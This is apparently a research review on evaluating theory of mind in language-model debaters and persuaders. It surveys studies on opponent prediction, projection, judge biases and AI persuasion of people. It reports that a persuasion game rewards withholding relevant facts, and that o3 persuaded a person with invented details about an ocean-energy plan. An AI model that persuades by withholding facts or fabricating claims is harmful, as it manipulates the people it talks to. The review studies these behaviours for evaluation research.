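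A constant guess uses no information about the opponent, so inferred beliefs should at least be more accurate than one. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 what its opponent expected it to do, its answers were less accurate than a constant guess, with an error of 0.027 compared with 0.013. Reporting this belief did not reliably improve GPT-5.4's forecasts of the opponent's next move either. The forecast error was 0.059 with the report and 0.064 without it, a difference that could be chance.

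The histories contained enough information for a better forecast. A predictor that the researchers had trained on other matches of this game reached an error of 0.019 from the same histories, though GPT-5.4 had no such training.

### Supplying the true beliefs

A poor result might mean that a model cannot infer beliefs, or that it cannot use them. A supplied-belief control separates the two by giving the model the other party's true beliefs. Xie and colleagues did this for 54 decisions from six matches:

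| Belief in GPT-5.4's prompt | Forecast error | Agreement with the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Its own earlier report | 0.043 | 36 of 54 (66.7%) |
| The opponent's true belief | 0.015 | 52 of 54 (96.3%) |

The researchers also supplied beliefs taken from other matches, which served the same purpose as the random beliefs in BEDA's burglar game. Supplying the true beliefs gained 0.30 points per round more than supplying these mismatched ones and 0.19 more than using GPT-5.4's own reports, so the reports were better than mismatched beliefs but well short of the truth. The gap between true and mismatched beliefs also shows that the gain came from having the correct belief, not merely from adding another number to the prompt.

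When given the opponent's exact rules, GPT-5.4 also computed the probability of the next move almost perfectly in 52 of 54 rounds. It struggled to infer the belief from the history, as o1-preview did in the persuasion game of Moore and colleagues. Still, six matches is a very small sample, and in a game with two choices, a simple rule can turn a supplied belief into a good move.

A trained predictor can also come to rely on information it won't have in a real debate. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast an opponent's moves from the history and a description of the opponent's type and settings. When they removed the description, the model's error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training with the description missing from half the examples reduced the error on new matches to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with the description always present. Developers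 who train a predictor for debates should leave out information that won't be available in a real one, as Han and colleagues did with ToMAP's classifier.

### Predicting well and choosing badly

In other experiments, models made accurate predictions and then ignored them. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict another party's behaviour literal theory of mind. They call the ability to adapt to that behaviour functional theory of mind, and they measure it by regret, the difference between the reward that the best possible play would have earned (*r*\*) and the reward the model did earn (*r*), here averaged over *T* rounds:

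regret per round = (1/*T*) · Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always plays the same move. If that move is rock, the model should soon play only paper. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so regret per round is 0 for perfect play and averages 1 for random play.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
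| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.074 |

Llama 2 almost always predicted the opponent's move correctly when asked, but it played nearly at random. Random play is a sound defence against an unknown opponent, but it fails to exploit one that never changes its move. Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.238 even when told the opponent's next move, well above that of the learning program, which wasn't told. GPT-5.4 used supplied information much better, which may reflect progress since these models, though the games also differed.

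By contrast, the DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason at length before answering, played very well but predicted poorly, so its stated predictions cannot have guided its play. It played less well when the opponent's moves depended on the model's own, and its regret rose to 0.906.

Newer models also show gaps in both directions. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, had models cooperate in a simulated house where each knew different facts and could send only a few messages. They kept only tasks that models could complete when everyone knew everything, so that failures would come from missing knowledge and not from trouble moving objects. On the harder half of the tasks, none of seven recent models completed any task in all three attempts, although they correctly answered 45.0% of questions about what their partners knew. The zero is partly due to the task generator, which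 worked mostly from examples that such models had already failed. On the standard half, Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of its attempts but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions about beliefs.

A developer therefore needs to score a debater's notes and arguments separately, because a debater with poor notes may still be adapting to its opponent in ways it does not write down.

### Projection

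A debater's notes can be wrong because the model attributes its own preferences or beliefs to the other party, an error called projection. People also make this error. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners considered objects the speaker could not see when interpreting the speaker's words.

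*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured projection in language models that negotiated over a job offer or a supply contract. Each negotiation covered five issues, and each side had a private table that divided 100 points among the issues. The researchers therefore knew exactly what both sides wanted and could calculate the value of every possible deal.

The messages in the 160 negotiations were polite and responsive, and reading them alone would not have revealed the flaws in the deals. The models reached agreement in 96.2% of the negotiations, but the average deal lost 20.5% of the value the two sides could have shared. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one of the five issues, yet 76.6% of the deals failed to include it. Picking at random from the deals both sides would accept would have done about as well on that issue.

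Li and colleagues then froze the transcripts and asked a model 2,880 questions about them, changing one factor at a time. In the main test, the model read a negotiation as an outsider with its own points table. For example, if the negotiator it was asked about cared most about salary and least about the start date, the model's table had the same priorities in one version of the test and the opposite ones in the other. The messages and offers were identical, so a model that relied on the evidence would give the same answer both times.

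The reader identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own priorities were the same, 51.6% when they were opposite, and 53.8% when its table was left unaltered. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the transcript did help. But when the evidence was unclear, the reader seems to have answered with its own top priority, which was correct when the priorities matched.

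Other changes mattered less. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in an assertive tone gave 52.5% accuracy, compared with 47.2% for an accommodating tone. Describing the negotiator as senior or junior made no difference to accuracy about the top priority, though the reader predicted that a "senior" negotiator would hold out for a slightly better deal.

One model answered all the questions, so other models may project more or less. But the effect was similar across transcripts, at between 13.8 and 17.5 points for every combination of negotiating model and role.

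The reader was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On a scale from 0 to 1, its confidence averaged 0.537 when it had the top priority right and 0.520 when it had it wrong. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found a related problem in 60 debates among ten models. The debaters privately put their chance of winning at 72.9% on average after their opening speeches and at 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up putting their own chance above 75%. These ratings were about winning rather than the opponent's beliefs, but they too rose when they should not have. The quotations in a debater's notes are therefore a better guide to its errors than a confidence rating would be.

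Li and colleagues also asked each negotiator what its partner believed about the negotiator's own priorities. The answers matched the partner's stated beliefs 72.5% of the time, though those beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time. Both had probably drawn their answers from the same conversation. Predicting what an opponent will say may thus be easier than working out its goals. Such predictions are often enough in front of a judge, who hears only the speeches, but not with a persuadee like the student who won't say why the programme for giving up smoking is unappealing.

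Li and colleagues suggest having the model commit to a hypothesis about its partner before it sees its own points table, though they did not test this. In a debate, the equivalent would be a first call in which the model describes one speaker's views from the transcript without being told which side it will defend.

### Why offer histories gave better results

An earlier study reached a more favourable conclusion. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, gave eight language models the offers that one side had made in a negotiation and asked how much that side valued each issue and each option. They used the answers to rank all the possible deals and compared this ranking with the true one. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. For comparison, they used a simple counting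 method, which gives more weight to an issue each time the negotiator leaves it unchanged from one offer to the next:

| Negotiation | Eight language models | Counting method |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Fruit | 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Energy | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Holiday | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Island | 0.58 to 0.85 | 0.90 |

The language models did well without any training for the task, but the counting method did slightly better. Averaged over the five negotiations, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best language model, o4-mini. Its advantage came from the Island negotiation, where the two sides' interests conflicted most. Some language models were better than the counting method at estimating how much a deal was worth to the negotiator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical error was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for the counting method.

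Several differences could explain why these results look better than those in *Mind or Message?*. Kuru and colleagues' prompt included advice on interpreting the offers, namely that early offers show the negotiator's true preferences and that an issue that rarely changes is important. This advice suited the negotiators, which were programs that made concessions over time. The models also had no stake in the negotiation, so they had no preferences of their own to project. They saw only offers, without messages that might mislead them.

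The results may also be closer than they look. On Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings, Kuru and colleagues' language models averaged 0.56 and the negotiators in *Mind or Message?* averaged 0.49. The comparison is rough because one study ranked hundreds of possible deals and the other ranked five issues.

No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the opponent's rules helps a great deal. A debate prompt can include such rules, as the firmness scale in the car example does by treating repetition and concrete examples as signs of a firm belief. But a human opponent may repeat a point because it is easy to defend, while keeping quiet about the objection that matters most.

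### A checking procedure for debates

An opponent's next speech is something a developer can observe, so the most practical check is to have the debater predict it. The debater should make its forecast after finishing its own speech, because the reply will depend on that speech:

> Your speech is finished and you have not yet seen the reply. For each counterclaim in your notes, give the probability, from 0 to 1, that your opponent's next speech will raise it. You may add one counterclaim that is not in your notes. You cannot change these numbers later.

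A person or another model then lists the counterclaims in the opponent's actual speech. Whoever does this should finish the list before seeing the forecast, because a vague prediction can be made to fit almost any speech.

Deciding what counts as a match can be difficult. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models simulate the questions that particular US Supreme Court justices would ask. A justice could reasonably ask many different questions at any point, so requiring each simulated question to match the one actually asked would be too strict. The researchers instead listed the legal issues raised in the real hearing. They counted a simulated question as a broad match if it touched some aspect of an issue, and as a narrow match if it covered the whole issue. In one example, the issue was whether a tax office's decisions are formal and binding or informal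 and without future effect. A simulated question about whether such a decision could be appealed counted only as a broad match.

The simulators covered most of the real issues, but they had many chances to do so because the researchers generated questions from nine justices three times for each opening statement. A debater that listed 27 objections would also cover most of what its opponent said, so the debate check needs a short list and a penalty for predicting objections the opponent never raises. People's impressions can't replace this kind of scoring, because human readers often found the simulated questions realistic even though the models used too few types of question and were too agreeable towards the lawyers.

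The true probabilities are unknown in a debate, so the developer compares each forecast with what happened, counting 1 if the opponent raised the counterclaim and 0 if it did not. The average squared difference is called the Brier score, and lower is better. In the car debate, suppose the debater has just cited the survey of shoppers and explained the exemption for disabled residents:

| Counterclaim | Forecast | Raised? | Squared error | Share of past opponents who raised it | Squared error of that share |
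|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops will lose trade. | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Disabled residents will lose access. | 0.7 | No | 0.49 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Traffic will move to nearby streets. | 0.2 | No | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The survey is unreliable. | 0.1 | Yes | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Average | | | 0.34 | | 0.29 |

Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, so here the debater did worse than a constant guess. It expected the opponent to return to a question it had already answered, and did not foresee an attack on the survey it had just cited. The shares from past debates are also constant guesses, because they are the same for every opponent. Over many debates they are usually harder to beat than 0.5, since most opponents raise only a few of the possible objections. A debater that cannot beat them has shown knowledge of the topic but not of this particular opponent.

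The developer can test for projection by changing the debater's assigned side. In the simpler version, the model reads the same transcript twice, once after being told to argue for the motion and once after being told to argue against it. Both times, it rates how firmly the same speaker holds each counterclaim. The ratings should not change, since the speaker's words are the same.

The other version runs the debate again with the sides exchanged. In their simultaneous debates, Carro and colleagues had both models argue both positions on every question, because some positions are easier to defend. Exchanging sides also helps check forecasts. A model that favours the car-free centre must predict objections it doesn't share when it defends the plan, but after the exchange it must predict arguments it might have made itself. If its forecasts beat the constant guess only after the exchange, it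 is probably projecting its own views onto its opponent. An average over both sides would hide this, which is why Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for parties with similar and opposed preferences.

One debate is far too little evidence for any of these comparisons. Forecasts within a debate tend to be right or wrong together, because a debater that misreads its opponent early will often repeat the mistake. Twenty debates with five forecasts each provide less evidence than 100 independent forecasts would. Xie and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole matches instead of single rounds when they calculated their margins of error, and a developer can do the same with whole debates.

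## Testing whether the arguments improve, and why

A debater may predict its opponent's next speech correctly and still argue no better than before. A developer therefore has to measure the arguments as well as the notes, and "better" can mean several things:

| Quality | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Changed opinions | Ask for the persuadee's agreement before and after the debate. | The change may fade, or false claims may have caused it. |
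| Wins before a judge | Have a person or a model choose between two debaters. | The judge may prefer one style or one side of the motion. |
| Relevance of rebuttals | List the opponent's claims and count those the reply answers. | A reply can answer several minor claims and miss the decisive one. |
| New arguments per turn | Compare each claim with the claims in earlier speeches. | A good rebuttal resembles the claim it answers. |
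| Soundness | Check the facts, and whether the conclusion follows from them. | True claims can still support a conclusion badly. |

Measuring agreement shift requires a comparison group, because people's answers drift even when nobody tries to persuade them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had 6,923 people hold text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders, mostly about British policy. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after, and compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. When they asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

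A changed opinion may not change what someone does, either. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and measured how much of it they donated to a charity. People who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

To measure how relevant a rebuttal is, a developer can weight each of the opponent's claims by how firmly the opponent holds it. The opponent of the car-free centre held its objections about shops, disabled residents and traffic with firmness 4, 3 and 1. A reply that answers the first two covers 7 of the 8 points, while one that answers only the objection about traffic covers 1. The ratings should come from the opponent or an independent reader. If they come from the debater's own notes, a debater that has misread its opponent will still get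 a good score.

Soundness needs a separate check because the people being persuaded rarely notice false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used a program to extract the factual claims from each conversation and verify them by searching the web. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

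### Where model judges mislead

Many of the studies so far used a language model as the judge because human judges are slow and expensive. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind with whether it changed real people's minds. Every model agreed only slightly with the human outcomes. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and to how closely an argument stuck to the topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. Asking them to judge as outside observers made all of them harder to persuade, but the size of the effect varied by persuasion strategy, so the wording of the judge's prompt could change which debater wins.

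Discounting novelty is a particular problem when testing opponent models, because a debater that understands an unusual opponent should sometimes make an unusual argument. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, tested six automatic evaluators on essays from public debates in the *New York Times*. Some of the evaluators were reward models, which developers train to score text as people would, and others were language models with instructions for judging. The first two columns of figures show how often an evaluator favoured essays whose main argument other writers had also used over essays with a unique one. The last column shows how often it favoured a model's essay over a person's essay with the same main argument:

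| Evaluator | Common argument preferred, human essays | Common argument preferred, model essays | Model's essay preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 74.7% | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| ArmoRM | 67.0% | 66.3% | 100.0% |
| MT-Bench judge | 64.3% | 69.4% | 89.3% |
| WildBench judge | 70.3% | 64.0% | 89.5% |
| Argument-quality judge | 62.0% | 63.7% | 96.2% |
| Creative-writing reward model | 59.3% | 61.8% | 50.7% |

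All six judges favoured common arguments, although the 59.3% could be chance. Kim and colleagues measured variety and not quality, so common arguments may also be better on average. But a debater that replaces a common argument with one suited to its opponent may lose points with such a judge even if it persuades the opponent. Before relying on a model judge, a developer should check on a sample of debates whether its verdicts match the persuadees' shifts in agreement.

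### Counting new arguments

Kim and colleagues also measured how often different writers make the same argument. They compared 1,039 human essays on 195 questions with essays by five models from different companies. A language model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which ones substantially overlapped. An argument is unique if it overlaps with no other in its group, but a small group will contain fewer overlaps simply because it is small. The researchers therefore calculated the share that would be unique in a random sample of *m* arguments from a group of *n*, where *d*ᵢ is the number of others that overlap with argument *i*:

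*U*ₘ = average over *i* of [ C(*n* − 1 − *d*ᵢ, *m* − 1) / C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) ]

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose three of five speakers argue for clean air, one talks about shops and one about ambulances. With all five in the sample, two arguments are unique, so the rate is 40%. In a random pair of speakers, a clean-air argument has a 50% chance of being unique, and the shop and ambulance arguments are always unique, so the expected rate is 70%. Comparing five people with two models would therefore make the models look more original than they are.

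In samples of equal size, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. When Kim and colleagues asked each model for a varied set of essays, its share of unique arguments rose to between 45% and 82%. A typical model still produced only about half of the distinct main arguments that people had made.

A debater that lists likely counterclaims from general knowledge will probably miss some of the less common ones. Together, the varied essays from all five models covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that just one person had made. Describing the person to the model helped only a little. Kim and colleagues gave the models a writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography and asked for an essay from that writer's perspective. When one model wrote from different people's perspectives, 18.4% of its supporting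 arguments were unique, compared with 41.0% of the people's own.

These figures compare separate essays. Within a debate, the question is whether a speaker keeps returning to the same points. Han and colleagues counted repeated word sequences for ToMAP, but a debater can avoid those by rewording. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, compares meanings instead. A model extracts the claims in each speech, and a text encoder measures how similar they are. Each claim's score is its similarity to the closest claim in any earlier speech:

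*r*(*claim*) = max over earlier claims of similarity(*claim*, *earlier claim*)

A speech's score is the average of its claims' closest-match scores. If it has two claims, with closest-match scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the speech scores 0.7.

The score is unreliable for single claims. On 200 claim pairs, it correlated only weakly with human judgments of repetition (0.195). A blinded language model ranked the pairs better (0.553). One reason for the score's weak correlation is that a rebuttal may have nearly the same content as the claim it attacks. A developer could reduce this problem by comparing a debater's claims only with its own earlier ones.

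Averages over many debates are more useful. Lai had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, debate 71 motions in six languages. A separate model judge tended to rate quality lower when similarity was higher. Instructing the models to introduce a new argument, example or consequence lowered similarity by about the same amount in English (0.023) and Chinese (0.020). But it clearly improved engagement and the quality of the final arguments only in English, so a debater can evidently say more new things without arguing better.

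Scores in different languages are also hard to compare. Chinese debates scored 0.047 higher than English ones, but most of the gap disappeared when Lai translated the Chinese debates into English and scored them again.

### A game in which telling everything fails

None of these measures shows whether a good argument came from understanding the persuadee. A persuader may convince many people with a familiar argument without knowing what they believe. Moore and colleagues designed their persuasion game, MindGames, to prevent this.

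A persuader and a persuadee discuss three proposals, for example on AI policy or on whether a school should stop serving meat. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three outcomes, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the persuadee to choose proposal A. The persuadee knows only five and initially prefers proposal C.

Suppose the proposals are plans for a city centre, and the persuadee wants more trade for shops, cleaner air and easier access for disabled residents. It already knows that plan C would increase trade. It does not know that plan A would also increase trade, that C would make access harder, or that B would increase trade and clean the air. None of the plans has any other effect. If each good effect counts as +1 and each bad one as −1, its choice depends on what it learns:

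| What the persuader reveals | A | B | C | Persuadee's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases trade. | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because a tie leaves its first choice in place |
| A increases trade, and C makes access harder. | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to reveal the two facts that help A against C and hold back the two that favour B. Praising A is not enough, and revealing every fact makes B win. Which facts to reveal and which to hold back depends on what the persuadee knows and wants, which changes from game to game. Because the game rewards leaving out relevant facts, a high score does not show that a debater is honest.

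A persuader could also win by luck. If it reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating itself, it wins when both helpful facts come up and neither harmful one does:

*P*(win) = (7/9)ⁿ · [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts. The second is the chance of drawing both helpful facts when every draw comes from the other seven. The product peaks at about 7.5%, when *n* = 6. Moore and colleagues used a higher figure, 10%, as the level of chance in their tests with a programmed persuadee.

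They called this persuadee a rational bot. It always chooses the proposal that best suits its values, given the facts it has, so flattery, emotion and repetition have no effect on it. It answers truthfully when the persuader asks what it knows or wants, but it volunteers nothing and never infers that the persuader is leaving something out. GPT-4o checks whether each message reveals a fact or asks a question, and the bot then gives a scripted answer.

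In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the persuadee knows and values, and can win with a single message. In the hidden condition, it must ask the persuadee for this information, work out which facts would change the persuadee's choice, and reveal only those.

### What happened with the bot and with people

The original study tested 124 people and several models. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games in the revealed condition but did no better than chance in the hidden one. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the test with o3, a later OpenAI model, and then replaced the bot with people. The table shows how often the persuadee ended up choosing the persuader's proposal:

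| Persuadee | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People given values to act on | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 was much better than people at using the bot's beliefs and much worse at finding them out. In the hidden condition, it revealed 5.3 facts per game and asked 4.7 questions, while people revealed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. Revealing facts before asking about values fails because the facts can't be taken back. In one game, o3's first message praised a proposal because it would speed up AI development and raise public trust. It asked about the bot's values only later, and learned that the bot disliked both effects.

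Some people never persuaded the bot in up to five games, while others persuaded it every time. Seeing the bot's beliefs didn't help people persuade it, so they may have struggled to work out which facts would change its choice.

The 6% is o3's result with the ordinary instructions. Moore and colleagues had tried hints and other small prompt changes on the earlier models, but they did not test o3 with a prompt that makes it ask about its partner's knowledge and values before revealing anything. They also suggest that o3 may have failed because it had trouble planning several steps ahead, had trouble remembering what it had already learned, or expected its partner to cooperate as people do. GPT-4o also misclassified some of the messages. In a check of 74, it missed 8 of the 34 that revealed a fact.

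In the second experiment, people played the bot's part and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best suited their assigned values. When beliefs were hidden, o3 now succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. o3 asked no more questions than before, averaging only 0.4 per game.

To find out why o3 did better, the researchers calculated what the bot would have chosen given the facts revealed in each game. When beliefs were hidden, o3's messages and the human persuaders' messages would each have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games. Almost all of the success with people therefore came from something other than revealing the right facts.

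Ties explain some of it. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, but a person could agree to the persuader's proposal without losing anything. People chose differently from the bot in 39% of games. In about half of those, the two choices looked equally good, and in the rest, the person's choice was better given all the facts. People never did worse than the bot, so o3 was not simply exploiting their mistakes.

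People also volunteer information. Someone who asks "What would this do for the economy?" reveals a concern without being asked. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a persuader who used such hints to pick the right facts would have persuaded the bot too. In the third experiment, where people acted on their own values, persuaders may also have changed what people cared about. In one conversation, o3 supported an ocean-energy plan with invented details about turbine speeds, kelp restoration and a 2% royalty for towns. The game specified only whether each outcome would rise, fall or stay the same. The persuadee chose the plan, but the argument would have failed a soundness check.

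The results with people rest on few games. The researchers kept a game only if the persuadee's choice before the conversation matched the best choice under that person's values:

| Experiment | Games started | Unfinished | First choice did not match | Games kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned values | 413 | 47 | 182 | 184 |
| Own values | 422 | 52 | 224 | 146 |

The exclusions make sense, since a persuadee who already preferred A would not need persuading, but they mean the 94% figure is based on only 18 games. When the researchers put the excluded games from the third experiment back, o3 no longer did significantly better with revealed beliefs than with hidden ones. It still did better than people in the revealed condition.

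Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning theory of mind. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion* (2025) similarly reports that models in debates changed the opinions of participants and audiences but could not show that they understood the deeper structure of the dialogue. A favorable agreement shift is therefore weak evidence that a debater understood its opponent or audience.

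### Later models

o3 dates from April 2025, and a newer model has done well on a related task. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models beliefs to create in other characters by acting instead of talking. To make Olivia believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't, a model might let her see it there, send her out of the room and then move it. Six models and a group of 40 people attempted 600 such tasks. GPT-5 completed about 80% and was the only model to beat the people.

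Slater and colleagues also turned each task into questions about a finished story. This shows whether a model that can create a belief can also answer questions about it. The figures are for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| Model | Passed both versions | Questions only | Actions only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 |
| GPT-5 | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 |

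Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the questions far more often than it acted successfully, the same gap that SimpleToM found. GPT-5 was about equally good at both. It also completed 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had failed, so a wrong answer about a belief did not reliably predict failure at the task.

GPT-5's success rate varied more than people's when the same tasks moved between settings such as a hospital and a hotel, so it may have relied partly on familiar associations.

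These tasks resemble the revealed condition of MindGames more than the hidden one. The characters go wherever the model sends them, and their beliefs depend only on what they have seen, so the model doesn't have to ask what they want. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, GPT-5.4, a later model, still struggled to infer its opponent's belief but used the belief well when given it. Better planning may therefore have improved models' ability to use beliefs sooner than their ability to infer them.

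### Persuasion by quantity

If models can persuade people without modelling them, some other ability must explain it. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that it is the ability to produce a lot of information quickly. Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared in advance. The AI systems still shifted opinions 4.6 points further. They wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

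The researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed. It lost 4.2 points, and its lead over debaters who had since practised against it disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

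In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the persuadee's values, or questions and careful listening than on facts. These approaches depend more on the persuadee's mind, but the conversations that used them were not noticeably more persuasive than the others. Research on tailoring by AI has mixed results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages tailored to the reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and a larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and others in which personalisation had only small effects.

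The experiment with slower AI is good evidence that length and speed matter, but it changed both at once and does not show why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that people may take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, or that more claims make it likelier that one will suit the persuadee. If the last explanation is right, making many claims could substitute for having an opponent model. Suppose only one of 50 possible points would change someone's mind. A speaker who knows the persuadee well enough to pick that point needs only one claim, while a speaker who picks points at random will include it 24% of the time with 12 claims and 74% of the time with 37.

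MindGames gives some evidence that revealing more facts or writing longer messages doesn't always persuade better. Against the bot, extra facts could make proposal B win. In the second experiment, after the researchers controlled for persuader type and the number of facts revealed, longer messages were associated with less success, and o3 kept its advantage over people. However, o3's messages there averaged only about 40 words, so the experiment is weak evidence about 300-word replies.

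Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI systems in their policy experiments to provide information. They did not compare this with a theory-of-mind prompt, so the results don't rule out a benefit from one. The results do show that a test of such prompts must control the length of the public speeches and count the claims in them. A model of the opponent should help most under a tight word limit, because a debater with unlimited space can answer every objection it can think of.

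### When one model writes both sides

Researchers often use a language model as the persuadee because human participants are expensive. If the same model call writes both sides of a conversation, the persuader's lines can draw on information that only the persuadee should have. For example, if a prompt tells the model to write a conversation with a smoker who secretly fears anxiety and weight loss, the adviser may mention yoga classes in its first sentence, before the smoker mentions anxiety. The adviser then appears to have inferred the fear, when the model read it in the prompt.

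*Persuasion Should be Double-Blind* (2025) describes a way to prevent this, which is to simulate the persuader and the persuadee separately and give neither access to the other's private information. The persuader then has to infer the persuadee's beliefs and desires from the conversation. The method produced 6,275 conversations on 35 subjects, which scored 95.56 on the paper's double-blind measure. PersuForGood, a collection of conversations between people, scored 97.77, and DailyPersu, another collection, scored 78.57.

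Separate calls do not prevent every leak. A program may accidentally pass the persuadee's private instructions to the persuader. A model may also predict the replies of its own copy unusually well, because it would reply similarly itself. A developer should therefore use a different model for the persuadee and check the transcripts for replies to concerns that nobody has yet mentioned. A few of these replies will be lucky guesses, but they should be no more common than when the persuader has notes about a different persuadee.

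### A test with five conditions

A fair test changes only what the debater knows about its opponent. The easiest way to do this is to split each turn into a call that writes notes and a call that writes the speech, even if the finished system will use one call for both. The developer can then exchange the notes and leave everything else the same. The agreement shifts in this table are invented:

| Condition | What the speech-writing call receives besides the transcript and facts | Agreement shift |
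|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Nothing | 8.0 |
| Equally long thought | Notes on the topic that don't mention the opponent | 9.0 |
| Random beliefs | Notes about a different opponent from another debate on the same motion | 8.5 |
| Inferred beliefs | The debater's own notes about this opponent | 11.0 |
| True beliefs | The opponent's real counterclaims and firmness ratings, in the same format | 15.0 |

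Comparing only the first and fourth rows would credit the theory-of-mind prompt with 3 points. The other rows divide that gain and show how much more is possible:

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Long thought minus plain prompt | +1.0 | The value of thinking longer |
| Random beliefs minus long thought | −0.5 | The effect of having a list of beliefs about someone, even the wrong person |
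| Inferred minus random beliefs | +2.5 | The value of the notes being about this opponent |
| True minus inferred beliefs | +4.0 | What more accurate inference could add |

The random beliefs serve as a control, as in BEDA's burglar game. Notes from another debate are a better control than made-up ratings because they look as plausible and contain as much detail as notes from the current debate.

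The notes must also have the same average length in the middle three conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models followed a requested word count only loosely, so they changed the request each day to correct the running average. If *E* is the desired average, *M* the average so far and *p* the share of the debates already finished, the next request is:

new target = (*E* − *p* · *M*) / (1 − *p*)

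If the notes should average 200 words but have averaged 230 over the first 40% of debates, the new target for the remaining debates is (200 − 0.4 × 230) / 0.6 = 180 words. The same method can keep the public speeches equally long.

True beliefs are easy to supply when the persuadee is a model, because the developer can assign it a private list of counterclaims and ratings. People can rate the counterclaims before the debate, but their answers only approximate their beliefs. In the third MindGames experiment, people's first choices did not match their survey answers in 224 of the 370 finished games. Participants in every condition should complete the same survey, since answering it may change what they think about.

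Each motion should appear in all five conditions, with the debater on the same side each time. Lai paired debates by motion this way. When the models debated again, the average differences held up, but the results for single motions changed a great deal. A test with people also has to be large. With about 1,000 conversations for each kind of human persuader, Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate the AI's lead to within about 1.5 points. With a quarter as many conversations, the margin would be about 3 points, so the hypothetical 2.5-point gain from knowing the right opponent could be due to chance.

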